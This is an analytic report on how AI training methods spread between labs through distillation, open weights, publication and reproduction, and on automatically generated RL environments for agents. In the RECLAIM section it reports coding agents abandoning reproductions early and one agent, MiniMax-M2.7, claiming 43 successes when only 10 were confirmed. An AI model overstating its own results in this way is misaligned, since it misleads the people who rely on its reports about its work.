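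There is little direct evidence of how much a lab gains from hiring or gossip. Ho cites a study of other industries, which found that a company's market value rose 2 to 3% when firms working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10%. That estimate covers every way knowledge spreads between firms, and market value is very different from model quality. Ho doubts that effects of this size could make up for having a tenth of a rival's computing power.

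### Distillation

With distillation, a lab doesn't need to know how its rival trained a model. It only has to collect enough of the model's answers.

Ho reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and that MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with the model. If each exchange was about 10,000 tokens long, as the researcher Nathan Lambert suggested, MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens. The examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 came to about 4 billion. The estimate for MiniMax depends on a guess about length, and the allegation comes from a competitor. scaling01 accepts that distillation happens but says we don't know its extent or how much it helps.

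Outsiders have also looked for signs of distillation in the words and phrases each model overuses. One such comparison could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on the outputs of OpenAI's models to those of Google's Gemini. Ho isn't sure how much weight to give this. He has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models may have learned from DeepSeek's. Models can also pick up one another's habits from web pages, as happened with V3-Base.

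Distillation can save a lot of training on a narrow set of skills. Ho estimates that training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs gave the same science score as several times more pre-training, and the same mathematics score as at least hundreds of times more. The evidence for broad skills is weaker. *Olmo 3* outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can save several-fold but probably not tenfold.

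Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, helps universities and start-ups most for its cost. At R1's launch price, 4 billion tokens of its output cost less than $9,000. But small groups usually train small models, which learn less from distillation. On the 2024 AIME, R1's distilled versions with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 55.5% and 28.9%, far below R1.

A lab can't distill a model it has no access to, so a company that keeps its best model for itself or a few customers protects its lead more than one that only hides its method. Imitation also can't teach a model everything about acting as an agent. Lambert argues that a model usually needs large-scale RL, in which it learns from its own mistakes. A stronger model can help with RL too, by grading the weaker model's attempts, which scaling01 counts as a form of distillation.

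### Starting from an open-weight model

A lab can also download a model and continue training it. MIT's Shayne Longpre told Fast Company Middle East that the gap between closed and open models was shrinking. The article linked this to progress now coming from RL and other training after a model's release. If so, a group that starts with a good open model can skip the most expensive stage and work on the part that is improving fastest.

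A second-tier developer can pay the roughly $6 million it cost to train V3-Base, and usually wants its own base model. A university group may be unable to do its project without a free one. Many of the published RL experiments, including *DAPO*, started from one of Alibaba's free base models.

The best open models are also becoming hard to use. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it, and training it further would take more. Groups without that equipment have to start from smaller models, whose initial guesses may not be good enough for RL to work well.

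Labs that build on open models also depend on other companies to keep releasing them. A lab that starts from the best open model is at least a few months behind the frontier, and it will fall further behind if the releases stop. Baidu switched to open weights after R1, but Meta, which used to argue for open models, has become less committed to them.

### What remains scarce

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho argues that a smaller lab can close a gap like this only with something that helps it more than it helps the leaders. If a new algorithm halves everyone's costs, the gap remains tenfold. Distillation helps followers more, but leading labs can also rediscover followers' methods, hire their researchers and read whatever they publish. He concludes that labs with a tenth of the computing probably can't compete at the frontier,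 though he doesn't rule it out after a breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

The shortage affects research more than the final training run, because most of a lab's computing goes to experiments. It may also get worse, because American companies are building much larger data centres while controls on chip exports hold back their Chinese competitors. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Leading developers can also use more copies of better models to speed up their own research.

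Training agents also requires tasks and graders, and none of the four routes supplies all of them. At the prices Barber and Denain's interviewees gave, ten thousand tasks could cost more than the final pre-training run for V3-Base. A second-tier developer can buy or build them, but a university group may lack the tasks and graders to use a frontier method even after learning it from a former employee of the company that invented it.

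### Do frontier methods work with less computing?

Some methods help a lab much more if it has a lot of computing power. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) studied pre-training and found that frontier developers had seen efficiency gains of tens of thousands of times. For smaller developers, gains from algorithms were much closer in size to those from better hardware. The changes that helped more at larger scales included the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, and the adoption of the Chinchilla scaling laws.

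According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), much of this progress amounts to a change in the exponent of a scaling law. Suppose a model's error falls in proportion to *C*^(−*a*), where *C* is the amount of computing, and a new method raises *a* by a fifth. A lab using the new method then does as well as it would have with *C*^1.2 under the old one, which is *C*^0.2 times as much computing. The figures in this table are invented, and one unit is the amount of computing at which the two methods do equally well.

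| Lab | Units of computing | The method is worth | Equivalent units under the old method |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group | 100 | 2.5 times the computing | 250 |
| Second-tier developer | 100,000 | 10 times | 1 million |
| Frontier developer | 1 million | 16 times | 16 million |

Before the method, the frontier developer has ten times as much computing power as the second-tier developer. If it keeps the method to itself, its effective advantage grows to about 160 times. If it publishes, the advantage grows to only 16 times. Publication therefore helps the second-tier developer a lot, though that developer still ends up further behind than it was before anyone had the method. The university group gains something, but not enough to affect the race.

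*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which a better algorithm has no effect until a lab has enough computing to use it. It also offers another explanation for what Gundlach and colleagues found. Developers may have discovered algorithms that suit large scales because they were increasing their computing and looked for algorithms to exploit it. In that case, smaller labs might find methods that suit them better if they looked. They have some reason to look. Ho suggests that a shortage of chips pushed labs like DeepSeek towards riskier ideas for saving computing. The savings from GRPO, for example, help even a group with very few chips.

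Gundlach and colleagues studied pre-training, and nobody seems to have made the same comparison for training agents. There are hints of a similar pattern in RL, since DeepSeek's early attempts failed on its small models and some methods Khatri and colleagues tested fell behind as compute increased. A small lab could also miss a technique that helps only in large runs, because it might try the technique, see no benefit and abandon it.

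*Two AI Metrics Diverged* predicts that developers with small budgets will catch up in the long run, partly because algorithmic progress spreads to everyone. It acknowledges that secrecy could slow this substantially, but argues that they will still catch up eventually as long as some progress is shared. Anyone deciding whether to publish this year needs a shorter-term forecast.

### Whom does withholding delay?

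Because labs have different routes to a method, the same secret can delay one lab by weeks and another by years. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this unequal delay for the weights of a finished model that people could use for attack or defence. If the developer withholds the weights, sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies and defenders such as open-source maintainers look for a substitute. Opportunistic attackers mostly lack other routes and benefit if the model becomes easy to download.

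Adversaries and defenders each find a substitute at a random time. The chance of success stays constant at a rate of *λ* per year, so the average wait is 1 ÷ *λ* years. A group with several routes, such as theft and distillation, adds their rates together. The chance that it still has no substitute after *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*). If the model is worth *q* to the group, releasing it at the start therefore adds, on average,

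*q* × *e*^(−*λt*)

to what the group can do at that date. Commey's example uses rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year, 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would still have no substitute. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it helps defenders more.

This isn't enough to show that release is better. Commey also accounts for misuse by opportunists, the wider benefits of access, and the impossibility of recalling published weights. He compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for chosen defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities. Permanent control was best in between 7.7% and 32.3% of combinations, depending on how wide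 a range of assumptions Commey allowed, and he did not estimate the ranges from data.

Early access can also help less than its length suggests. If defenders take two years on average to put protection in place and adversaries take three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start works only 11% of the time.

The delay formula applies fairly directly to methods. Suppose that without a paper, a second-tier developer would take six months on average to get a method and a university group two years (both numbers are invented). After a year, the developer would have a 14% chance of still lacking the method, and the university a 61% chance. So publication adds about 4.5 times as much to the university, provided the method is equally useful to both. If the method works much better with more computing power, as many pre-training methods seem to, the developer could still gain more from the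 paper.

The rest of Commey's model is harder to apply to training methods. It assumes that a group either has an adequate substitute or doesn't, but a lab can have the equations without the environments. It also holds the release of data and training code fixed, and assumes that one group's success doesn't affect another's. With methods, one lab's success often does affect others, as when DeepSeek worked out how to train a reasoning model and then published its method.

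The model's harms also come from attackers, while people worried about acceleration are concerned about frontier developers, including well-intentioned ones. The model would need to treat those developers as a separate group. They would probably have a high *λ*, because they can quickly find a method themselves, and a high *q*, because they have the computing power to use it. A high *λ* reduces what they gain from a paper and a high *q* increases it, but nobody has measured either.

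## What is gained and lost by withholding code and datasets?

Many labs publish a paper that explains a training method but withhold the code and data. DeepSeek did this with R1, and Moonshot did the same with the tools and tasks behind Kimi K2. Anyone who wants to use the method or check the result then has to rebuild the missing parts, which takes time, skill and computing power. People who want to check the result usually have less of these than people who want to use the method.

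The compromise is rarer at academic conferences. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search for the materials behind a sample of NeurIPS 2025 papers. Of the 687 papers it could fully classify, 77% came with code. Another 13% had no code but relied on public data.

### How hard is it to rebuild the code?

For *PaperBench*, an OpenAI project, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) chose 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference and worked with an author of each to list everything a full replication would have to achieve. The lists contain 8,316 items in total, some on whether the code looks correct, some on whether it ran, and some on whether its results match the paper. An attempt's score is the weighted share of items that it passes. Although the papers were highly rated, they left things out, so their authors also supplied clarifications.

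Eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning then tried to replicate four of the papers from scratch. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts scored 41.4% on average after 48 hours of work. So a skilled person with a good paper, help from its authors and permission to use AI assistants can work on a replication for a full working week and still score below 50%.

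Withheld code is a much lower barrier for a frontier lab that already has working training software. Cottier similarly estimated that the lack of GPT-3's code delayed Meta less than EleutherAI. A university group with two doctoral students may have to write all of its training software or piece it together from public projects.

### Can AI agents do it instead?

In early 2025, AI agents using models that are now well out of date mostly could not reproduce papers without the original code. The best agent that Starace and colleagues tested on all 20 papers, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 wrote a lot of code in its first hour and then barely improved, even when it had 36 hours.

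By December 2025 agents had become much better at writing the code. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCode*, describe a system that works in stages:

1. It turns the paper into a plan that lists the files, equations and settings.
2. It writes one file at a time, and keeps short summaries of the finished files so that it doesn't have to reread them.
3. Where the paper is vague, it can look for similar code in other people's public projects.
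4. It runs the program and repairs the errors.

DeepCode scored 73.5% on a lighter version of PaperBench. On five of the papers it scored 85%, compared with 59% for Claude Code and 40% for OpenAI's Codex. On the three papers that people had also attempted, it averaged 75.9%, slightly above the 72.4% for the best human attempts.

The human comparison is weaker than it sounds. In the lighter version, a model reads the code without running it. The people who scored 72.4% on this measure are apparently the same ones who scored 41.4% when their programs also had to run and produce the right results. Code can look right and still not work, and Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.48) between o1's scores on the two versions. DeepCode's third stage also matters here because a lab that withholds its own code can't stop an agent from borrowing from similar projects.

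*RECLAIM* (September 2026) is a harder test because the agents had to produce the published result. For each of 100 papers, Salunkhe and colleagues chose in advance one number to reproduce, a tolerance and a computing budget. They sorted the papers by what their authors had actually released, then ran each of four agents once on every paper. Another model read the logs, traced every reported number back to the run that produced it, and scored the attempt out of ten, with eight or more counting as a reproduction.

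| What the paper's authors released | Papers | Reproduced by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Reproduced by the best agent for that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 14 (41%) | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data | 33 | 9 (27%) | 9 (27%) |
| Data only | 33 | 4 (12%) | 5 (15%) |

Without code, the agents typically failed through carelessness. In 38 of the 132 attempts on these papers, the agent rebuilt the method but never checked any of it against the paper's numbers. In another 24, it ran the wrong experiment. Failed attempts across the whole benchmark used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so most of the agents gave up or treated the work as finished with plenty left. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, but the grader confirmed only 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, with 19 reported and 27 confirmed.

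Better agents seem likely to make these mistakes less often. Rebuilding without checking was already rarer in the two stronger agents than in the two weaker ones. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost. A frontier lab can use its own best model and have an engineer correct it, so 15% is probably too low for such a lab. An attempt cost about $12 on average, so the lab could also afford many attempts.

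For training agents, though, 15% could be too high. Every dataset in the benchmark was public, and no experiment needed more than 96 hours on one high-end chip. A lab that withholds its data as well as its code gives readers more to rebuild, and RL runs can take thousands of chip-hours. We also can't tell from the table exactly how much the missing code mattered, because the three groups contain different papers, and those without code may be harder to reproduce anyway.

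In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face ran a larger and messier experiment, inviting people to use their own coding agents to reproduce papers from that year's ICML. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, but only 266 (12%) were fully reproducible. Missing materials and small-scale tests caused some of the shortfall. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* offered early participants $20 of computing each, which is about ten chip-hours at the price *RECLAIM* uses. Many participants probably used 2026 frontier models, but the results don't separate these from weaker ones.

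Withholding code therefore still causes a delay, but the delay is shrinking, probably fastest for the labs with the best agents.

### Checkers need more than rivals

A rival can benefit from a method without reproducing the paper's reported result. The rival's engineers can build a rough version and keep it if their own model improves, or drop the idea and try another if it doesn't.

A checker who gets a different number learns much less, because without the original code it is hard to tell whether the claim is false or the checker misread an equation or chose a poor setting. In the ICML challenge, independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Withholding code can therefore delay a frontier rival by a few weeks, while leaving a checker unable to tell whether the claim is true.

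Withholding code has one advantage for checking results. It forces people to write their own, so they don't inherit the original program's mistakes. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, distinguish getting the same result in the same set-up from getting the same finding with different methods or data. The second is stronger evidence, and it requires somebody to build something new. But a checker who has the original code can do both, and can compare the two programs line by line when their results differ.

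Released code is not always usable. Starace and colleagues found that researchers' own code was often incomplete or had bugs. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the complaints people post about public code as a record of what stops them from reproducing published work.

### The reinforcement-learning gains that shrank

In the months after R1, many groups reported that RL had made small open models much better at mathematics. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested these claims by running the released models with the same software on the same type of rented chip. They tuned the sampling settings for each model so that none was at a disadvantage.

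They first measured how much a score can vary when the model stays the same. A language model picks its words partly at random, and a number called a seed fixes those random choices. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Scores on the small tests varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choices are, moved some scores by up to 15 points, and using different computers moved one score by 8 points. Some of the original papers had reported only a single run.

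Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore averaged ten runs on each AIME exam. The table gives some of their results. The indented models started from the one above them.

| Model | How its developers trained it | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek's smallest distilled model** | Imitation of R1 | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| – Open-RS2 | RL | 31.3 | 22.7 |
| – STILL-3 | RL | 34.7 | 24.0 |
| – FastCuRL | RL | 36.3 | 27.0 |
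| – DeepScaleR | RL | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | Pre-training | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| – LIMR | RL | 30.7 | 7.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | Ordinary chat training | 12.3 | 7.3 |
| – OpenThinker | Imitation of R1 | 30.5 | 26.0 |
| – OpenThinker2 | Imitation of R1 | 53.0 | 41.0 |

The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but in the controlled comparison, neither its models nor STILL-3 improved significantly on their starting point. FastCuRL did better on the 2024 exam, but much of its advantage disappeared on the 2025 one. Of the models that started from DeepSeek's smallest, only DeepScaleR kept its gains across the tests.

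RL helped models that had not already learned from R1, though usually less than ordinary chat training did. LIMR gained ten points on the 2024 problems but lost about one on the 2025 problems, which suggests that its training had fitted it too closely to the older exam.

This shows that a reader in early 2025 who believed the published scores would have wasted time on methods that did little. It doesn't show that RL fails at larger scales, because the models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and DeepSeek and later Khatri and colleagues got large gains from bigger runs.

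Hochlehnert and colleagues could run this check because the developers had released their weights. They did not need the training code, since they tested finished models and did not train any. From these tests they could tell that a particular model was no better than its starting point, but not whether the method had failed or the developers had an unlucky run. To find out, someone would have to train several models with the method and several without it, and would want the original code.

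A lab that wants outsiders to check its scores can help them a lot by releasing the model's weights and the evaluation code. A frontier rival would learn little from either about how the lab trained the model, but smaller labs could imitate the model or build on it, and anyone could misuse it.

### What safety researchers and governments lose

Suppose a safety researcher wants to know whether a new training method makes agents more likely to cheat their graders. They need to train one model with the method and another without it, then compare them. If the developer withholds its code, they have to write the training software themselves, which may add months to the study. If they find no cheating, the developer's version might still cause it, because the two programs may differ in some way nobody has noticed. A group with no engineers may not be able to do the study at all, and would have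 to rely on whatever the developer decided to test.

Independent checks already seem to be rare in this field. Navaie (2026, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*) examined ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. Only one met his standard for transparency. He coded all the papers himself, and with so small a sample, the true share with independent verification could be as high as about 28%, but checking is still unlikely to be common.

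Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams worry that if governments can't tell which findings are solid, the companies that hold the evidence can influence the rules more easily. They draw a comparison with a 2010 economics paper that linked high public debt to slower growth. Politicians used it to support spending cuts, and other economists later found missing data and calculation errors. An AI law that relied on a false claim about a training method could go wrong in the same way.

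### Datasets raise different problems

A dataset can pass on capability directly, depending on what it contains. Complete solutions are enough for distillation, but problems with only final answers still require RL. In the table above, OpenThinker gained 18 points on the 2024 AIME and nearly 19 on the 2025 exam by imitating R1's reasoning, and few of the RL projects came close to those gains.

The equivalent for agents is a record of every action in a successful attempt at a long task. A lab that publishes thousands of these records lets smaller competitors copy some of its agent's skill without knowing its training method. A frontier lab would probably gain less, because its own agents can already produce good attempts. A developer could release the tasks and withhold the records, or release only the few dozen that readers need to understand the results.

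Privacy is a reason to withhold some data, regardless of whether releasing them would affect AI capabilities. Records of agents working in a real office could contain names, emails and passwords, and a lab can't take them back once other people have downloaded them. Removing the names may not be enough, because the details of a message can identify the person who wrote it. A lab can sometimes replace the real records with invented ones, but then someone checking its results can't be sure that the invented records would give the same result as the real ones.

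Publishing a dataset may itself infringe copyright, since it gives other people's work to everyone who downloads it. A lab can avoid some of this risk by publishing a list of sources and a program that collects them, so that each reader gets the material from its owner. But web pages change and disappear, so a later reader may get a different dataset. Withholding the dataset doesn't make the original collection any more lawful. Navaie's proposal for public release includes data only "as legally permissible", which leaves the lab's lawyers to decide how much to release.

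If a lab publishes the problems it uses to evaluate its agents, they can end up in the training data of later models, which will then score well by remembering the answers. That is a good reason to keep some tests secret. But if the lab hides its training data, outsiders can't check whether it contained the test questions. Light-R1 found MATH-500 problems in several training sets, which was possible only because those sets were public. When training data is hidden, people have to infer contamination from a drop in scores on a newer exam, as with LIMR.

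A lab can also choose its training data to suit a test without copying any of its questions. OpenThinker2 did far better than the first OpenThinker on both AIME exams but worse on three other mathematics tests. Its developers had left all three out of their announcement. Hochlehnert and colleagues took this as a sign that the developers had fitted their choice of data to the tests they reported.

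### Partial release

The kinds of partial release that OpenAI tried with GPT-2 work differently for a training method. Delaying the code keeps it from people who want to check the result for as long as it keeps it from rivals. If the paper comes out at once and the code a year later, other groups may spend that year building on a result that nobody could test. Giving the code to vetted researchers avoids this, but the lab usually chooses them and may want a say in what they publish. Redaction works well if the sensitive part, such as passwords in a log, is separate from the part that needs checking, but badly if the lab removes the settings that make the method work.

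A smaller version lets people test the software without much compute, but they may learn little about the method from it. If DeepSeek had released only a demonstration on its small models, where RL failed, a careful checker might have concluded that the method was useless.

Navaie arranges these choices as a ladder with four levels:

- **L0, public:** the code, the evaluation software, the results and any data the lab can legally share.
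- **L1, public with redactions:** the same, without sensitive prompts, weights or details of attacks, and with a recorded reason for each removal.
- **L2, controlled access:** the sensitive material goes to vetted outsiders under agreed terms.
- **L3, delayed release:** the lab announces now that it is holding something back and why, and releases it once the risk has fallen.

He designed the ladder for research that makes claims about safety, and he wants to separate the evidence for a claim from the means of building the system. He compares this to drug companies, which publish their trial plans and side effects but not how they make the drug. The evidence and the means are harder to separate for a training method, because the best evidence that a method works is somebody else training a model with it.

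### A worked case

A hypothetical group of five university researchers has found a rule that, unlike ordinary GRPO, gives more credit to the steps that mattered. The group reports that success on tasks of about 200 steps rose from 30% to 45%. It trained an open-weight model in environments that someone else had already published. It now has a paper containing the equations, along with the training code and settings, 4,000 tasks, 50,000 recorded attempts and the trained weights.

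The table assumes the group publishes the paper immediately at the first three levels and holds it back for a year at L3.

| Level | What a frontier rival gets | What a smaller rival gets | What a checker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: everything | The rule, and a few weeks saved on code and settings | A working recipe, a trained agent and attempts to imitate | Everything needed to retrain the model, rerun the tests and look for test questions in the tasks |
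| L1: no settings, weights or recorded attempts | The rule and most of the code | The same, but with a costly search for settings | Code to inspect for mistakes, but no model to test and no easy way to retrain one |
| L2: full access for two outside teams | The rule, and later the news that others have confirmed it | The same, with all the code still to write | Everything, for the two chosen teams, and only the paper for everyone else |
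| L3: a notice now, the rest in a year | News that somebody has improved training on long tasks | The same | Nothing to test for a year |

The frontier rival gets the equations at every level except L3. Its engineers can write the code themselves, so moving from L0 to L2 delays them by weeks at most. The smaller rival and most checkers lose far more. So if the group is worried that frontier labs will move faster, L1 and L2 mostly slow people other than the ones it is worried about.

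L2 can also unintentionally help a frontier lab. If two independent teams announce that this rule works, the lab can skip some of the computing it would have used to test it. The group can't avoid this if it wants the public to know that its claim is true.

Even with the code, the check would be expensive. Suppose one training run takes 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000 at $2 an hour. A fair test might need three runs with the new rule and three with the old one, costing $60,000 in total. Most university labs would need help with the computing as well as the code. At L2, the group could choose teams that have enough computing power.

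Under Navaie's procedure, the group could not decide on a restriction by itself. The lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert would have to sign a public record stating the level chosen and a date or condition for reconsidering it. Anyone could challenge the decision, and a second committee with at least half new members would then review it. This would make it harder for a temporary restriction to become permanent through neglect, though five researchers might struggle to find two outsiders with the time.

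The committee's form would also need changing. Members use it to record who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale, but the worry in this case is that a competent lab will use the rule exactly as the group intended. The committee would do better to ask which frontier labs probably lack the rule and how soon they would find it.

If most of them have it or soon will, the group may as well release everything at L0, apart from any private data. If they probably lack it and the gain is large, the group should hold back the equations, because withholding only the code would do little to slow them. It could combine L3 with L2 and let two outside teams test the rule during the year, so that a false claim doesn't go unexamined until the release.

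## Should automatically generated training environments be released?

The university group in that example could test its rule because someone else had already published environments. At the prices Barber and Denain heard in interviews, the group's 4,000 tasks would have cost between $800,000 and $8 million. Language models can now write environments for a tiny fraction of that, so a developer with a good generator has to decide whether to release the environments, the generator, both or neither.

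### Why environments are scarce

Fixed datasets are poorly suited to training agents. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* that a dataset's difficulty stays the same while the model improves, so its examples may be too hard early in training and too easy later. With an environment, a lab can change the tasks as the agent improves, and the agent sees the results of its actions.

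Labs can rarely train agents on real websites and company systems, though these would be the most realistic places to practise. An agent in training may have to repeat a task many times from the same starting point, and many services have no interface that a program can use. Some owners also object to agents. According to Barber and Denain, Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most other agents. Hand-built environments avoid these problems, but there are few of them, and τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, has only three.

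A lab can also have a language model simulate the website's replies. This takes little programming, but the model may contradict itself, for example by listing an order that the agent has already cancelled. The lab also pays for a model call at every step. In the generators described below, the model instead writes a program once, and that program keeps the records and responds to the agent.

### How Agent World Model builds an environment

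Agent World Model is a generator from the University of North Carolina and the data company Snowflake. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, used it to produce 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 did the writing, in this order:

1. Starting from the names of 100 popular websites, the model proposes new scenarios, such as an online shop. The pipeline keeps those in which users create, change and delete records, and drops near-duplicates.
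2. The model writes ten tasks for each scenario. An agent must be able to do each one with programmed tools alone, and the user has already logged in.
3. It designs a database that can support those tasks and fills it with invented records. A task about cancelling an order, for instance, needs an order to cancel.
4. It lists the tools an agent would need, then writes the Python program behind them. Each tool reads or changes the database.
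5. It writes a grader for each task, in the form of code that compares the database before and after an attempt.
6. The pipeline runs the database, the sample records and the program. If something fails, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to five times.
7. The agent trains with GRPO. Each round uses 64 tasks with 16 attempts at each, so the software starts 1,024 separate copies of the environments.

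GPT-5 judges whether the agent completed the task (a reward of 1), partly completed it (0.1) or failed (0), based on the output of the code from step 5 and a record of what the agent did. A badly formatted tool call ends the attempt immediately with a reward of −1.

An average environment has 35 tools and nearly 2,000 lines of code. The costs that Wang and colleagues list add up to about $57 per 100 samples, or less than ten cents per task. Human-built tasks cost thousands of times more, but the comparison is unfair to the people who build them, because nobody checked most of the generated tasks by hand. The pipeline also allowed an error rate of up to 10% at each stage to save money.

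Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in late 2025, completed only 62.6% of the tasks. About a third need three tool calls or fewer. Another 18% need eleven or more, and neither Claude nor GPT-5.1 could solve most of these.

### What agents learned from it

Wang and colleagues trained three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 526 of the environments because they lacked the computing power to use all 1,000. They tested the models on three benchmarks that were not used to generate the environments: BFCLv3 (which tests whether a model calls the right tools), τ²-bench, and MCP-Universe (which uses real online services). The table also gives their results for training in environments that GPT-5 simulated, and for models trained with EnvScaler, another generator. The EnvScaler team had not released a 14-billion-parameter (14B) model.

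| Test | Model size | Before training | Simulated environments | EnvScaler | Agent World Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 4B | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.1 | 64.5 |
| | 8B | 53.8 | 52.5 | 36.8 | 65.9 |
| | 14B | 61.3 | 67.7 | – | 70.2 |
| τ²-bench | 4B | 15.8 | 13.7 | 29.0 | 22.6 |
| | 8B | 26.4 | 31.3 | 39.4 | 33.5 |
| | 14B | 36.7 | 31.4 | – | 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe | 4B | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
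| | 8B | 6.7 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| | 14B | 8.4 | 10.6 | – | 12.3 |

Agent World Model improved every model on every test, which is good evidence that practice in generated environments carries over to other environments. But the gains were mostly on easy tasks. On BFCLv3, the 8B model improved by 27 points on tasks needing few tool calls and by only 1 point on those needing the most. On real services, the best of these agents failed almost nine times out of ten.

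The environments also barely improved the smallest model when Wang and colleagues changed either of two details of the training method. They normally let the agent see only its last few steps during training, because they planned to run it that way afterwards. When they trained and tested the 4B model with its full history instead, its BFCLv3 score rose only from 54.9 to 55.4. When they let the grading code decide the reward without GPT-5's judgement, the score rose to 55.7. So if a lab publishes its environments but keeps its training method secret, other labs may gain very little from them.

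The number of environments also matters. Training on only ten made the 4B model much worse, and its scores rose as the number increased to 100 and then 526.

### EnvScaler

In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) built 191 environments with about 7,000 scenarios, each with its own starting records, task and grader. Their generator starts from tasks in two existing datasets rather than a list of websites, works out what kind of system each task would belong to, and writes that system.

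EnvScaler also checks its environments more thoroughly before training. One model sends 100 requests to the new environment's tools, including some that should fail, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. A second model reads the code and the results and decides whether the tool behaved correctly. Song and colleagues discarded any environment that passed fewer than 85% of these tests. The checking, done mostly by GPT-4.1-mini, accounted for three-quarters of the roughly $1 cost of each environment. Each scenario cost another six cents.

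EnvScaler's graders consist only of code. They check the final records against a list of conditions, and the reward is the share of conditions met. An agent can therefore take any route to the goal and earn partial reward for meeting only some of the conditions.

The team first had a larger Qwen model attempt tasks in 140 of the environments and trained smaller models to imitate about 9,000 of its attempts. The team then applied RL in the other 51 environments. The 8B model's results give the most direct comparison in these papers between an agent trained in openly described environments and a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The first row covers only the part of BFCLv3 with several rounds of conversation, so its scores differ from those above.

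| Test | Qwen3-8B | After imitation | After imitation and RL | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3, multi-turn | 28.9 | 37.0 | 41.9 | 40.0 |
| Tau-Bench | 38.2 | 41.4 | 44.8 | 57.5 |
| ACEBench-Agent | 60.0 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 77.5 |

An 8B model beating GPT-4.1 on one test is impressive for its size, but GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025 and is far behind current closed models. Imitating a stronger model's recorded attempts produced most of the gain on two of the three tests, so the environments were useful partly as a place to record good attempts. A lab that releases its environments but withholds its recordings protects less than it may expect, because anyone with access to a strong model can make new ones.

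Song and colleagues report gains on BFCLv3, whereas Wang and colleagues found that EnvScaler's 8B model had become much worse on it. The two teams used different parts of the benchmark, and Wang's team made every model access tools through the type of interface used in the team's own environments, which may have favoured its own agents. The scores are hard to compare without an evaluator who has no stake in either generator.

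### Outsiders try the environments

EnvScaler's release made one such check possible, as a by-product of another study. In *EnvSched*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used the environments to study which tasks an agent should practise on next. They trained four Qwen3 models with RL on 2,550 of EnvScaler's tasks and averaged each result over three runs.

When they chose tasks at random, their gains were smaller than the original ones. After 200 rounds, the 8B model's score on the multi-turn part of BFCLv3 had risen from 28.9 to 33.9, while Song and colleagues had reached 37.6 using RL without imitation. Its score on ACEBench-Agent fell slightly, from 58.7 to 55.3. These results suggest that a small lab shouldn't expect the published gains just from downloading the tasks, though they aren't a failed replication, because the two teams used different RL algorithms.

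Yang and colleagues then improved training on the same environments by changing how they chose tasks. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same task, so they used earlier results on similar tasks to predict which tasks would produce the most varied rewards. They filled half of each batch with those tasks and the other half with tasks from the environments the agent had seen least. Averaged across the three tests, the 8B model scored higher after 40 rounds than at any point in 120 rounds with randomly chosen tasks.

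This example supports arguments both for and against releasing environments. Outsiders tested a published result, then found and published a cheaper way to train. Any developer with its own environments can now try the method on them.

### Coding tasks from GitHub

Generators for programming tasks can start from real software. In the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team describes two methods. The first uses pull requests, the changes that programmers propose to projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The team splits each one into the faulty program, the repair and the tests. An agent then builds a working copy of the program and writes a script that must tell the faulty version from the repaired one.

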